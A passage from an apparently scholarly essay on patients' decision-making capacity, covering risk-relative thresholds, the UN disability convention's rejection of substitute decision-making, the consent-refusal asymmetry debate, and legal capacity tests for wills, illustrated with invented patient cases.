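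A woman who had diabetes long before she had dementia may still be able to decide about her insulin, because she is using old knowledge, but may be unable to decide about a lung disease that her doctor diagnosed last week. She may have particular trouble when she has to hold several treatments in mind and compare their chances of success. But she may still be able to say whether she wants doctors to resuscitate her, or which of her children should speak for her, because those choices depend on values she has held for years.

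Mellgard and Gligorov discuss a study in which Scott Kim and colleagues assessed whether people with Alzheimer's could make three decisions. They judged 54.8 per cent able to appoint a surrogate, 37.7 per cent able to consent to a randomised trial, and only 3.8 per cent able to consent to a trial in which some participants would have sham surgery, an operation with no treatment. These figures fit the complexity account, since a person must understand more to join a trial than to appoint a surrogate, and more still to grasp that she might have surgery only as a comparison. As Mellgard and Gligorov acknowledge, the figures also fit the risk-ability scale, because the assessors may have set a lower threshold for decisions that seemed safe and a higher one for those that seemed dangerous. The researchers also used a different questionnaire for appointing a surrogate. A better test would have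 assessors judge what people understood without knowing how dangerous the decision was.

The proposal would raise the threshold when a decision is complex for a patient because her memory is poor. This counts her poor memory against her twice, since it already makes the decision harder for her to understand. It would be fairer to keep the standard the same and use her diagnosis as a guide to what the assessor should check most carefully, and what she might write down or explain again.

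Mellgard and Gligorov also reject Culver and Gert's view, which they describe as treating capacity as a global ability that doesn't vary with the task. They reply that a person can have a good memory for numbers and a poor one for names, and that either can get worse when she is tired. But Culver and Gert said that a person may be competent to make one kind of medical decision and not another, so the two accounts agree on more than Mellgard and Gligorov suppose.

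The complexity account may require people to abandon the intuition about risk rather than explain it. Even Parker, who rejects the risk-ability scale, accepts that a dangerous decision can be simple and a safe one complicated. Many people would look more closely at a patient who refused to have his appendix out than at one who turned down a complicated but nearly useless drug. Mellgard and Gligorov can reply that these people are worried about the patient's welfare and should keep that worry out of the assessment of his ability. But they also hold that almost no concern for welfare could justify overriding a capable refusal. They must therefore let a man die of appendicitis if he understands his simple decision, even if his reason for refusing is poor, whereas Culver and Gert would operate.

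### Where the fixed level should lie

All these accounts require a sufficient level of ability, but none of them defines that level. Den Hartogh argues that a fixed level is also hard to justify. If it must not depend on the patient's welfare, only her interest in running her own life can justify it. But anyone who can tell her options apart and pick one has that interest and can exercise it, so the level would be low enough for nearly every patient who can speak to pass. Hardly any defenders of a fixed standard want that. If they raise the level to save people from foolish mistakes, they are considering welfare after all. Since some mistakes are much worse than others, they then have no obvious reason to set the same level for every decision.

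Den Hartogh also considers a richer idea of autonomy, in which people run their lives by a fairly stable set of values. This would justify requiring more than the bare ability to choose, because a badly confused person may choose something unrelated to her values. But some decisions affect how a life goes far more than others, so this idea also supports a required level of ability that varies with the decision.

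The most promising argument for a fixed level appeals to equality. Ordinary adults may refuse dangerous treatment without proving how well they reason. A patient who decides as well as the weaker decision-makers among them should have the same right, however much is at stake. This argument sets the required level near the bottom of the ordinary adult range, without considering potential harm. Grisso and Appelbaum set their cut-offs for impairment in a similar way, though they did not intend them as a test of capacity.

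Somebody still has to choose how near the bottom to set the level. If it is the score that 95 per cent of healthy adults reach, the other 5 per cent fall short, although nobody proposes to take their medical decisions away. A lower level avoids this but protects fewer of the people who can't decide. Den Hartogh could add that society lets ordinary adults make grave decisions partly because testing everybody would be intolerable, which doesn't show that their ability is good enough.

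Like the others, the risk-evidence scale requires a specified level of ability, because p is the probability that a patient meets that level. Two assessors may agree about everything a patient has said and how bad each kind of mistake would be, yet reach different verdicts because one has a higher level in mind.

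## Proposals to replace the capacity threshold

Supporters of fixed and risk-relative standards agree that an assessor should find a patient either capable or incapable, and that this finding should settle who decides. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* describes Clough's objection that, under this yes-or-no test, people who are "just about capable" get no help, and people who fall short lose the whole decision even though they might have managed part of it. Several proposals would settle who decides in some other way.

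These proposals differ in how they would handle the case of Irene, an invented patient. She is 74, has moderate dementia and is in hospital with a kidney infection. A few days of antibiotics through a drip would almost certainly cure her, and without them the infection will probably reach her blood and kill her. When the nurse brings the needle, Irene pulls her arm away and says she wants to go home. After three explanations she still can't say what the drip is for. On the standard test she lacks capacity, so her brother can consent to the treatment for her.

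### Article 12 and General Comment No. 1

Many disability-rights campaigners object to the brother's power. Article 12 of the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*, a 2006 United Nations treaty, gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". States must give them access to any support they need to use it, and must provide safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". The article doesn't mention mental capacity or surrogates.

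In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, concludes from it that a state may never take away a person's legal capacity because of weak decision-making skills, even for a single decision. The committee defines legal capacity as the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them, and holds that everybody has it. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies. Under this rule, a person's authority to decide would no longer depend on mental capacity.

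The President's Commission rejected judging patients by status or outcome and kept the functional approach. The UN committee rejects all three approaches. One of its objections to functional tests is that the people who use them claim to measure the inner workings of the mind accurately, and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails. This objection has some force, but the committee's own scheme also requires people to work out what somebody else wants.

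The committee's other objection is that the functional test discriminates. It accepts that states can restrict legal capacity, for instance after a bankruptcy or a criminal conviction, if they do so on the same basis for everyone. A functional test could formally meet that condition, since any adult might fail it. However, the committee also objects to rules whose effect is discriminatory, and doctors mostly test people who have a diagnosis or who refuse advice, so many healthy people who reason badly go untested. Defenders of the test have to explain why that difference is fair. Their usual answer, that testing everyone would be intolerable, gives little justification to the people who are tested.

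### Support instead of a surrogate

The committee wants states to replace surrogates with supported decision-making, which is help that lets a person make her own decision. It might come from a trusted friend, an advocate, a sign-language interpreter or a bank that explains its accounts in plain language. A person does not have to fail an assessment to get support, and she can turn it down. She can also write down in advance what she wants and choose when the document takes effect. Her supporters must not frighten, deceive or manipulate her, and she keeps the right to take risks and make mistakes.

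Irene's brother would become her supporter. He might sit with her in the morning, when she is most alert, and explain that the drip is the quickest way home. The doctor might offer tablets instead. If she still refused, she would probably die, because her brother could not consent for her and the committee forbids forced treatment even in a crisis.

Austria's Second Protection of Adults Act, in force since 2018, is less strict. A doctor who thinks an adult can't decide about a treatment must try to bring in relatives, friends or specialists who might help her decide. If she can then decide, the decision is hers alone. If she still can't, a representative decides, guided by what she wants, and normally needs a court's approval if she objects. That approval isn't required when the delay would endanger her life, so Irene might well get her antibiotics. People who can no longer grant a full power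 of attorney may still choose their own representative if they roughly understand what that means.

There is little good evidence on what such laws achieve. In observations on Article 12 compiled by the International Disability Alliance, the UN committee asked Austria to train the staff who apply the Act and to evaluate regularly how the authorities implement it. An evaluation would also need to show, for example, how many people who would previously have had a guardian decided for themselves, and how they fared. Passing a law isn't enough. In 2025, according to the International Disability Alliance, the committee found that large numbers of disabled Finns were still under guardianship despite reforms to the country's guardianship law.

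### People who cannot decide even with help

The most common objection to the committee's position is that support can't help everyone. A patient in a coma can't decide about surgery even with support, and a man who believes his doctors are actors may keep believing it however patiently his sister explains. The committee answers that when serious efforts fail to discover what someone wants, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests.

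This does change what the surrogate must ask, and some judges already come close to it, as Peter Jackson did with Mr B. But somebody still has to do the interpreting. The committee also says that states must not let substitutes consent to treatment for disabled people, and recommends that nobody make a decision about a person's body without that person's own consent. A surgeon with an unconscious patient can't follow both that recommendation and the advice about best interpretation unless an interpretation counts as the patient's consent. If it does, whoever makes the interpretation is still acting as a surrogate.

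Irene's case raises a different difficulty because her wishes are clear but conflict. She wants to go home and to be rid of the needle, but if she refuses the needle, she will probably never go home. The Comment tells her supporters to respect her will and preferences, but not what to do when these conflict.

In 2018 the committee made its position stricter by changing one word. The original Comment defined a substitute decision-making regime as one that removes a person's legal capacity, allows others to appoint a substitute against her will, and bases decisions on her objective best interests. The committee corrected "and" to "or", so any one of these features is now enough. In the view of Mental Capacity Law and Policy, the committee had always meant "or", though the new wording covers far more legal systems.

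A general comment doesn't bind states, and most have not followed this one. Most jurisdictions require a functional test, and a growing number use one like that in England and Wales (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021, *Broad concepts and messy realities*). When Ireland ratified the treaty in 2018, it declared that the treaty allows others to decide for a person where this is necessary and safeguards exist. It also reserved the right to keep such arrangements if the treaty is found to forbid them. Germany reformed its guardianship law in 2021, but in 2023 the committee complained that some substitute decision-making remained.

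Ireland's reading fits the treaty at least as well as the committee's. Under Article 12, measures relating to legal capacity should be proportional, last for the shortest time possible and be regularly reviewed by a court or similar body. Those limits make more sense for a guardian's powers than for a friend's help. The committee has a better case that support should come first, because a state that offers a surrogate before trying support takes away decisions that people could have made.

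### Refusing because of a burden or a goal

Navin, Brummett and Wasserman (2021), in *Three Kinds of Decision-Making Capacity for Refusing Medical Interventions*, keep the concept of capacity but argue that there is more than one kind. The standard test requires what they call comparative capacity, the ability to understand and compare all the options, including no treatment. They think a patient who lacks it may still have the authority to refuse treatment.

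Their argument began with a real consultation. Mrs P, a 77-year-old with dementia and kidney disease, came to hospital from a nursing home after refusing food and medicine for five days. With dialysis, drugs and feeding, she would probably have recovered enough to leave hospital. She said she didn't want "any more procedures or tubes in me" and just wanted to go home, but she couldn't explain why she had a catheter in her chest. Her doctors set a high threshold because refusing treatment would probably kill her, and they found that she lacked capacity. Her daughter agreed to dialysis and a feeding tube, which staff could provide only by sedating and restraining Mrs P. Mrs P pulled the tube out, and the doctors offered to put another directly into her stomach.

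Mrs P may have had burdens-based capacity. A patient has this if every treatment on offer involves at least one burden that she rejects so strongly that no likely benefit could make up for it. Dialysis would keep her attached to a machine, and both kinds of feeding involve a tube. She doesn't need to know how the tubes differ, just as someone who can't bear to move house doesn't need to view any houses. Before accepting her refusal, the staff should check that she gives the same reason consistently, that nobody is pressuring her, that her refusal doesn't stem from a delusion or mental illness, and that she understands roughly how serious the consequences could be. If she meets these conditions, her daughter can't overrule her.

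Goals-based capacity works in a similar way. Suppose Arthur, a farmer with dementia, has pneumonia and refuses to go to hospital. He can't remember the name of his illness or say what the hospital would do. But he knows that going there means leaving the farm, and he would rather die at home. To have goals-based capacity, he needs to see only that every treatment conflicts with the goal that matters most to him.

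Navin and colleagues want more evidence for this than they would ask of a patient who passes the standard test, because Arthur has serious impairments and his goal has to outweigh everything. The evidence could be his own explanation now. If he can't give one, it could be something he told his daughter years ago, or his decision at 60 to turn down an operation because it meant a month away from his animals. Evidence from his past would normally guide a surrogate, but here it helps to show that the refusal is Arthur's own.

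Irene's case depends largely on what she objects to. If she objects only to the needle, she has no burdens-based objection to tablets. If she doesn't realise that she could die, she is like the child in the paper who refuses all vaccines because he hates needles, and her brother should decide. But if she has said for years that she wants no more treatment, and still understands that this could mean dying, her refusal stands even though the drip is safe and would almost certainly cure her. Drane would set the most demanding standard for her in this case, whereas Navin and colleagues don't raise the requirement with the stakes.

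Much depends on their safeguards. Terence would rather die than gain weight, which is about as strong an objection to a burden as anyone could have. Only the condition about mental illness prevents this objection from counting, and to apply that condition an assessor must decide whether the illness produced the refusal. Tan and her colleagues ran into the same problem with anorexia. Mrs P's wish to die might also come from depression, which dementia would make harder to recognise.

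There may also be a simpler way to reach the same verdicts. Garrett, Moskop and Parker (2022) argue for parsimony in evaluating capacity in *Against Multiplying Clinical Ethics Standards without Necessity*. One parsimonious approach would keep a single kind of capacity and ask what the patient needs to understand to make her particular refusal. Someone who rejects all tubes needs to know less about tubes than someone choosing between them. Mrs P could then refuse without a new category of capacity, but her case would still show that doctors often ask patients to understand things irrelevant to their reasons.

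### Abandoning the concept

Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, consider this revision too conservative because it still ends in a yes-or-no finding about the same four abilities. They propose making no such finding.

Fogal and Schwan compare two patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both are 40, have moderate paranoia and mania, and have had blood poisoning from an infected toe. Their doctors want to amputate the toe to be sure of clearing the infection. Both refuse, partly out of paranoia and partly because they don't like the idea of losing a toe. Hansel also has diabetes and lung disease, so another bout of blood poisoning would almost certainly kill him, but Gretel's would be treatable. Their abilities are identical and their decisions equally complex. Fogal and Schwan think doctors should overrule Hansel and respect Gretel's refusal.

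The risk-ability scale gives those answers by finding that Hansel lacks capacity and Gretel has it. Fogal and Schwan object that capacity is supposed to show whether a patient's decision is autonomous, and Hansel's is as autonomous as Gretel's. Doctors who overrule him are therefore being paternalistic while telling themselves that his autonomy isn't at issue. They might say that his decision isn't autonomous enough to deserve respect, but then neither is Gretel's. Nor can his incapacity justify overruling him, because the assessor reached that finding by weighing his welfare against his autonomy, so doctors who cite it are using the result of the argument as a premise.

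Keeping the required level of ability fixed would avoid these problems, but it would treat Hansel and Gretel alike. Fogal and Schwan accept paternalism towards Hansel and want doctors to admit to it. They propose a tested measure of how autonomous a decision is, expressed in degrees and independent of risk. The doctor would weigh the result against the patient's welfare, her values, any harm the treatment itself would do, and fairness. A decision that scored high enough would be final whatever the stakes, and most adults would reach that level.

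Suppose that decisions scoring 70 or more out of 100 are final, and that Hansel's and Gretel's refusals each score 55. Neither refusal is final, so their doctors weigh each one directly against its risk. The risk of death outweighs Hansel's refusal, but a treatable infection doesn't outweigh Gretel's. A risk-ability scale that required 70 for dangerous refusals and 50 for safer ones would give the same answers. The practical difference is that doctors who weigh directly would record that they overruled Hansel's partly autonomous refusal in order to save his life, and a relative or judge could dispute that reasoning.

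Irene would probably get her drip on this view. Her refusal has some weight, since she dislikes needles and wants to leave. Schwan, in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, argues that appeals to autonomy mix two concerns, whether a choice fits the person's own commitments and whether she controls what happens to her. These conflict for Irene, because treating her takes away her control but is the most likely way to get her home. If staff had to tie her down for days, that harm would also count against treatment.

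### The case for one clear verdict

Hospitals and courts have practical reasons to want a finding of capacity. A nurse on a night shift needs to know whose agreement counts, and she can't learn that from being told that it depends on the balance of considerations. Fogal and Schwan can reply that their method also ends with one person in charge. A doctor, with a psychiatrist or ethicist where necessary, would record who decides and why, and the nurse would read the record.

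A better defence is that requiring a finding of incapacity limits what doctors may do. *Coercive measures in psychiatry* (2026) describes how Swiss professional bodies use it this way. The Swiss Society of Psychiatry and Psychotherapy recommends that doctors establish incapacity before they restrict anyone's liberty, because such measures aren't legitimate for people who have capacity. Without that requirement, a doctor who is sure that treatment would help has less to prove before imposing it. Fogal and Schwan's upper line gives the same protection, but only to patients above it.

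Fogal and Schwan answer that the present system also overrides capable people and abandons incapable ones. Interviews with Swedish psychiatrists support part of their criticism. *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* reports that the psychiatrists tended to treat whether a psychiatric patient had capacity and whether involuntary treatment was warranted as the same question, although Swedish law doesn't make incapacity a condition for such treatment. They seem to have decided what to do first and then judged capacity to match. If so, requiring a finding of incapacity would do little to restrain them, but there is also little reason to trust them with more discretion.

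Once the judges in Mrs Candura's appeal had found her competent, they didn't need to ask whether her likely recovery was worth more than her wishes. If she had scored just below Fogal and Schwan's line, they would have had to ask. Courts can check a claim about what a patient understood more easily than a claim about how much her refusal should weigh. Fogal and Schwan leave aside the legal consequences of their proposal, and they still hope to design the measure of autonomy it depends on. Until somebody has built and tested that measure, doctors would be weighing a quantity they can't reliably estimate. They could still routinely record how far the danger influenced a finding of incapacity.

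## Can someone be able to consent but unable to refuse?

A nurse asks whether a patient has capacity in order to decide whether to act on his choice, but on the risk-ability scale the answer can depend on what he chooses. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, gives the example of Joe, who needs a safe and simple operation to remove an early cancer. Joe could die if he refuses, while accepting carries little risk, so he may have the capacity to accept the operation but not to refuse it. Philosophers call this the asymmetry between consent and refusal, and it is probably the objection to the scale they have discussed most.

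### The argument in steps

1. The ability a patient needs for a decision rises with the harm the decision could do him.
2. Refusing the operation could kill Joe, while accepting it carries little risk.
3. Joe therefore needs more ability to refuse the operation than to accept it.
4. Joe's ability falls between those two levels.
5. Joe therefore has the capacity to accept the operation and lacks the capacity to refuse it.
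6. But accepting and refusing are two answers to one question, and a person who is able to decide a question can give either answer.
7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so at least one of the earlier steps is false.

Critics conclude that step 1 is false. Step 2 is true of many real treatments, and step 4 will be true of somebody unless the two levels are almost the same. Defenders of the risk-ability scale therefore have to deal with steps 5 and 6.

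The case for step 6 is strong. Culver and Gert pointed out that a patient has the same things to understand whichever way he decides. The philosopher Neil Manson adds that a rational choice requires him to grasp both what the treatment involves and what will happen without it. Joe can't sensibly agree to surgery unless he knows what refusing would mean. Mark Wicclair developed the objection to asymmetrical capacity most fully, and Graber, in *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone*, calls the idea conceptually incoherent. If the surgeon asked a psychiatrist whether Joe had capacity before Joe had decided, then on the risk-ability scale she could only reply that it depends on what he decides.

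The ethicist John Harris called the idea "palpable nonsense" in discussing a court case about a minor, as Lawlor (2016) recounts in *Cake or Death?*. The law in many places lets adolescents consent to treatment without always letting them refuse it, but that rule need not rest on a difference in ability. Lawlor (2017), in *The Importance of Disambiguating Questions about Consent and Refusal*, describes a doctor who offers an adolescent life-saving treatment, expecting him to agree. When he refuses, the doctor treats him anyway, on the grounds that he is not yet a competent adult. The doctor has not found him able to consent. Manson explains the legal rule by saying that adolescents share the power to permit treatment with other people. If a parent can also permit it, the doctor can proceed with the adolescent's consent alone, and his refusal is not enough to stop her. That arrangement may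 be unfair, but it is coherent, and the argument about Joe doesn't count against it.

### Accepting the oddity, or counting two decisions

Buchanan and Brock accept step 5. They wrote in 1986 that a patient who is competent to consent to a treatment is not necessarily competent to refuse it. They see no contradiction in this, because they treat a finding of capacity as a judgment about whose decision should bind the doctors. The reasons for letting Joe decide may be strong enough when he is about to accept treatment but too weak when he is about to make a fatal mistake by refusing it.

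Govert den Hartogh points out in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* that authority does not depend on what the person who has it decides. A government with authority over the roads can tell people to drive on the left or on the right. If Joe's decision counts only when he agrees with his surgeon, Joe has no authority over the operation. The surgeon would have operated whatever he said, so his consent permits nothing. Schöne-Seifert calls this illusory autonomy and also worries that a patient who needs a surrogate won't get one, because everybody treats his agreement as settling the matter. A surrogate who knew Joe well, such as his sister, might have asked about other treatments.

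Brock later attacked step 6 more directly. He argued that consenting and refusing must involve different reasoning, if only because they end in different choices, so a patient might be capable of one and not the other. Brock is right about the reasoning a patient actually does. A man might accept surgery because he wants to live, or refuse it because he thinks the surgeon is an actor, and only the refusal would rest on a delusion. But an assessor could find that delusion whether the refusal was safe or dangerous, so Brock's point does not support letting the required ability depend on risk.

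Ian Wilks used the analogy of a tightrope walker of moderate skill, who has the same chance of reaching the other side whether or not there is a net below. Wilks thought it natural to call him competent to walk with the net and incompetent to walk without it. If so, competence depends partly on the danger, which is external to the person.

However, walking with a net and walking without one are different tasks, while Joe has only one question to decide. The walker's competence is also a matter of balance and nerve, so a closer parallel to Joe's would be the walker's ability to decide whether to go up without a net. That depends on how well he judges his own skill and understands what a fall would do to him. He needs the same understanding to decide to keep the net.

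### Cake or death

Lawlor thinks the critics have refuted only one reading of "asymmetry of competence", that Joe is less able to refuse than to accept, and knows of no one who defends it. The phrase could also mean that Joe has one level of ability, which is high enough for accepting but too low for refusing. Manson's point that a patient must understand the same things for either answer concerns Joe's level of ability, not the level each answer requires.

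Lawlor defends requiring different levels of competence for different options without using the tightrope example. He borrows a joke from the comedian Eddie Izzard, in which a Church of England inquisition offers its victims "cake or death?" The decision is very easy, but choosing death by mistake would be far worse than choosing cake by mistake. Lawlor sees nothing incoherent in requiring more competence of the person who chooses death. He argues that how hard a decision is and how much depends on it are separate matters, and that both can affect how much ability is enough.

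Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker replied that Lawlor had linked a scale of risk to a scale of difficulty without a rational way to translate a position on one into a position on the other. Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, summarises their case. They suspect that the tightrope example confuses competence with safety, since the net makes the walker safer but no more competent. They accept that a harder decision might require more ability, but point out that dangerous decisions are often easy. Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022) maintained this view later that year in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*.

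To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose that Joe's choice scores 2 out of 10 for difficulty and that refusing scores 9 for risk. A person with an ability of 2 can fully understand the choice. If the risk raises the required ability to 9, the extra ability seems to serve no purpose.

Lawlor's defenders can answer that ability also affects how often people make mistakes. Someone who can only just follow a choice may get it wrong one time in ten and a more able person one time in a hundred, and it is reasonable to tolerate fewer mistakes when one could be fatal. So the scales are rationally linked, and "nonsense" is too strong a word. But the link doesn't justify the asymmetry. Once Joe has said yes, there is no longer a danger of a mistaken refusal, and a mistaken yes would do him little harm. That is a good reason to let his yes stand, but it doesn't show that he was able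 to make the decision.

Pugh also objects that walking a tightrope competently includes not falling off, whereas many accounts of autonomy allow a person to decide autonomously and come to great harm. The mistakes that matter therefore have to be failures by Joe's own standards, such as refusing surgery he would have wanted if he had been thinking clearly.

The cake example also fails to separate the risk-ability scale from the risk-evidence scale. Hardly anyone prefers death to cake, so choosing death is a sign that the person misheard or is unwell. Pugh would require the same ability of someone who chose cake and someone who chose death. He would accept the first choice after a basic check and want the most thorough assessment possible before accepting the second.

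### One finding for both answers

Den Hartogh's reply is better because it gives up step 5 and keeps most of step 1. When a patient agrees to what his doctor recommends, the doctor presumes that he has capacity and has no reason to check. A dangerous refusal gives her a reason. If she then finds that Joe lacks capacity, the finding applies to agreeing as well as refusing. If Joe changes his mind the next morning, his agreement is invalid and the surgeon still needs a surrogate's consent.

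This would have mattered to Mrs Candura if the appeal judges had found her incompetent. Buchanan and Brock's account could have let the surgeons operate if she later agreed, but den Hartogh's would have required her daughter's consent even then.

On den Hartogh's account, danger can still raise the threshold, because a question with a deadly option may require more ability than a question without one. Schöne-Seifert, who rejects the sliding scale, agrees that this version avoids the asymmetry objection. A patient might be able to decide either way about nose drops but unable to decide either way about treatment for severe nerve damage. The asymmetry argument therefore rules out only giving a patient the authority to answer a question one way but not the other. Den Hartogh does allow some asymmetry, since he thinks a patient may have the authority to choose among several options but not to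 choose a much more harmful one. If Joe could pick any treatment but not refuse them all, he would control only the details.

Patients who refuse treatment are also still more likely to have their capacity checked than those who agree. If two men have the same poor grasp of their illness, the one who agrees may have surgery on his own consent, while the one who refuses is assessed and loses the right to decide. This is not a contradiction, because their capacity is the same and only their doctors' knowledge of it differs. But the many impaired patients in the MacArthur study who were agreeing to treatment would get no more protection than before.

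Douglas thinks the asymmetry lies in how competence is assessed. He distinguishes the true standard of competence, which is the ability that makes a decision autonomous, from the test, which is the performance an assessor asks to see. Only the test is open to choice. Doctors mostly offer treatments that are good for their patients, so wrongly passing an incapable patient usually does more harm when he refuses than when he accepts. Douglas would therefore make the test harder for refusals. Joe might then meet the true standard for both accepting and refusing, but fail the test for refusing.

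Pugh objects that Douglas counts the harm of leaving an incapable patient untreated but not the wrong of treating a capable one against his will, which may also be greatest when the stakes are high. A harder test makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Pugh would keep the same test and collect better evidence, which should reduce both errors. His example is Elliot, who has agreed to move into a care home, breaks his leg, and then tells hospital staff he won't go back. He seems depressed and confused. A psychiatrist might find that he isn't depressed, which would prevent a mistaken finding of incapacity. His daughter might say that he had always felt differently about the home, which would give the staff a reason to talk to him again. Such enquiries are expensive and can distress patients or undermine their trust in their own judgment, so Pugh reserves them for serious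 decisions.

Wilks anticipated this argument. He objected that a teacher who sets an easier exam is lowering the standard, not just checking less carefully whether students meet it. Pugh replies that the teacher must already have some idea of what it is to have learnt the material. A student who passes an easy exam without learning the material still hasn't learnt it. His result is mistaken, and Wilks can't describe it that way unless the standard and the test are different things.

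Pugh's answer to Wilks is convincing, but his own view gives no guidance once the assessor can't get better evidence. If she has talked to Elliot's daughter and the psychiatrist and still thinks it only 60 per cent likely that he has capacity, she has to decide which mistake to risk. To do that, she needs something like Douglas's comparison, but one that also counts the wrong of overriding a man who has capacity.

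### Whether the threshold follows risk or disagreement

A risk-relative standard nearly always requires more ability for the answer doctors dislike, so critics suspect it of hidden paternalism. Wicclair objected that if the threshold can always rise, the rule against overruling capable patients becomes meaningless. Schöne-Seifert adds that an assessor might never find anybody competent enough for certain choices, such as suicide. Den Hartogh wants risk to count but agrees that the rule has become a tautology, and would have doctors say openly that they are weighing the danger.

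Some defenders of risk-relative standards deny that the standards are paternalistic. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, a strong opponent of paternalism, wanted dangerous choices to be more fully voluntary than safe ones and regarded this as a guard against error. Buchanan and Brock answered that any such policy protects some incapable people by overriding the choices of some capable ones, and that it makes sense only to someone who thinks preventing the harm matters more than avoiding the overriding. They hold that view themselves, so their theory is at least openly paternalistic. The paternalism may still not be visible in a patient's notes, where the doctor writes only that the patient lacked capacity.

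Defenders of the scale reply to the charge of emptiness that the threshold depends on the danger of the patient's choice, not on the doctor's disapproval. Consider Ruth, an invented patient who has been a Jehovah's Witness for twenty years. She is bleeding after an operation and refuses a transfusion that would almost certainly save her, because she believes God forbids it. A surgeon who shared her faith would approve of her refusal, which would lower a threshold based on disapproval. But she would be just as likely to die, so a threshold based on danger would stay the same. The reply is therefore right in principle. In practice, doctors recommend whatever they think will do the least harm, so the choices they disapprove of are usually the dangerous ones.

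Ruth's refusal is about as dangerous as a refusal can be, so she must meet Drane's highest standard. She probably would if she could calmly explain her beliefs and what will happen to her if she refuses. Another Witness, just as devout, might be frightened and able to say only that blood is wrong and that she knows she will die. This second Witness might fail the highest standard, even though she understands her situation as well as most adults would. Pugh treats a Witness's refusal of blood as a standard example of a decision that doctors should respect, and it would be a mistake for a scale to protect only Witnesses who can explain their beliefs well.

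The obvious fix is to cap the ability that the scale can require. If the cap were an ordinary adult's ability, doctors could not overrule anyone of ordinary ability, however dangerous the decision, so the rule would forbid something definite. Defenders of the scale have seldom said what the cap is, and until they do, the objection that the rule is empty has some force.

Measuring risk by the patient's own values, as Roberts proposes, helps the frightened Witness more directly. The transfusion is the dangerous choice for her because it would violate what she cares about most, so she needs little decision-making capacity to refuse it. But a Witness who accepted blood would then face the higher threshold, and her doctors would have to question her capacity just after she agreed to let them save her life. Few would, and it is hard to believe they should. Den Hartogh avoids this by treating the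 fit between a choice and a person's lasting values as one consideration among several. This would support the refusal without weighing as heavily against a change of mind.

On the risk-evidence scale, the staff would check whether Ruth knows that she will probably die, how long she has held her belief, and whether a relative is putting pressure on her. Once they were satisfied, the decision would be hers, and they would follow the same process for the other Witness.

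### How much of the dispute is about words

Noah Berens and Scott Kim reviewed 36 articles and 5 books from this literature in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*. They searched three databases and added works they knew or found in other papers' references. Of the 41 works, 22 supported the risk-ability scale, 12 supported only the risk-evidence scale, and 7 supported neither. Eleven raised the asymmetry objection, and 15 answered it in ways that conflict with one another.

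Berens and Kim also recorded how each author defined capacity. An externalist definition makes capacity depend on a person's abilities and on outside circumstances such as risk, while an internalist definition makes it depend only on her abilities. Of the 26 publications they could classify, 17 were externalist and 9 internalist. Sixteen of the externalist publications supported the risk-ability scale, and none of the internalist ones did.

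An author's definition therefore predicts the verdict almost perfectly, but this is less informative than it looks, because saying that capacity depends partly on risk comes close to endorsing the scale, and saying that it depends on abilities alone comes close to rejecting it. We can't tell from the figures whether the definition or the verdict came first. Among the 15 publications that Berens and Kim could not classify, 6 supported the scale. Lawlor is the only externalist exception. They placed him with the supporters of the risk-evidence scale, although Douglas and Pugh both read him as saying that the required ability itself varies. Berens and Kim say that the coding took judgment, and Kim's own book defending the scale is one of the 16.

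How authors measured well-being is a more interesting predictor, because it doesn't determine the verdict by definition. Of the 15 publications that relied mainly on a shared or objective idea of what is good for people, 12 supported the scale, compared with only 2 of the 6 that relied mainly on the patient's own idea. These numbers are small, but they suggest that part of the disagreement is about who decides what counts as harm.

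We can find the verbal part of the disagreement by asking what happens to Joe instead of whether he has capacity. Suppose a thorough assessment shows that he has ordinary ability, but the risk-ability scale requires more ability for a refusal this dangerous, and he cannot give a reason for refusing that anyone finds adequate.

| Account | Does Joe have the capacity to refuse? | May his doctors operate? |
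|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Brock | No | Yes |
| Culver and Gert | Yes | Yes, because his refusal is seriously irrational |
| Pugh | Yes | No |

As den Hartogh observed, Buchanan and Brock differ from Culver and Gert mostly in wording. Both pairs disagree with Pugh about whether Joe gets the operation, and agreeing on a definition would not remove that disagreement.

At the low end of the scale, the dispute is almost entirely about words. Schöne-Seifert, like supporters of the scale, would let a woman with severe dementia have her way about trivial things. She differs only in denying that this is respect for the woman's authority and in wanting a surrogate to take responsibility for the decision.

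## Legal capacity for wills, gifts, contracts, marriage and medical treatment

Philosophers have mostly argued about patients, but judges also decide whether people had the capacity to make a will, give away their savings, sign a contract or marry. They apply a different test to each act, so a person may have the capacity for one and lack it for another on the same day. Each test is harder to meet in some circumstances than in others. The reason may be that the act is complicated, that a lot depends on it, or that the judge wants stronger evidence, and judges don't always say which.

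### Wills

The English test for wills comes from *Banks v Goodfellow* (1870). John Banks believed that evil spirits and a dead man were pursuing him, and he left his property to his niece. The court upheld his will because the delusions had not affected what he did with his property. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales, lists four elements in the test. The person making the will must be able to understand that she is making a will and what it will do, the extent of her estate, and who has a claim on it, such as her children. The fourth element is that no disorder of the mind or delusion impairs her understanding or influences her affections.

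The test of capacity to make a will gets harder to meet as the estate and the family get more complicated. A widow with a cottage, a savings account and one son has little to keep in mind, whereas a farmer with scattered land and four children who have all worked on it has much more. The value of the estate makes no difference in itself. The usual argument for the risk-ability scale, on which a more dangerous decision requires more ability, does not explain why the test requires so much. That argument balances a person's self-determination against her well-being, but a will takes effect only after she has died. The test seems to protect her relatives instead, along with the wishes she would have had if she were well.

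Disputes about wills usually depend on indirect evidence, because the testator has died. In *Hughes v Pritchard* (2022), discussed in *Borkowski's Law of Succession* (Sloan, 2025), a man with moderately severe dementia changed his will after one of his sons died. His GP found that he had capacity but wrongly thought the changes were minor. The trial judge decided that the man could not appreciate how much he was changing. The Court of Appeal disagreed, giving great weight to the evidence of the solicitor who had discussed the will with him, and held that a testator doesn't have to justify changing his mind.

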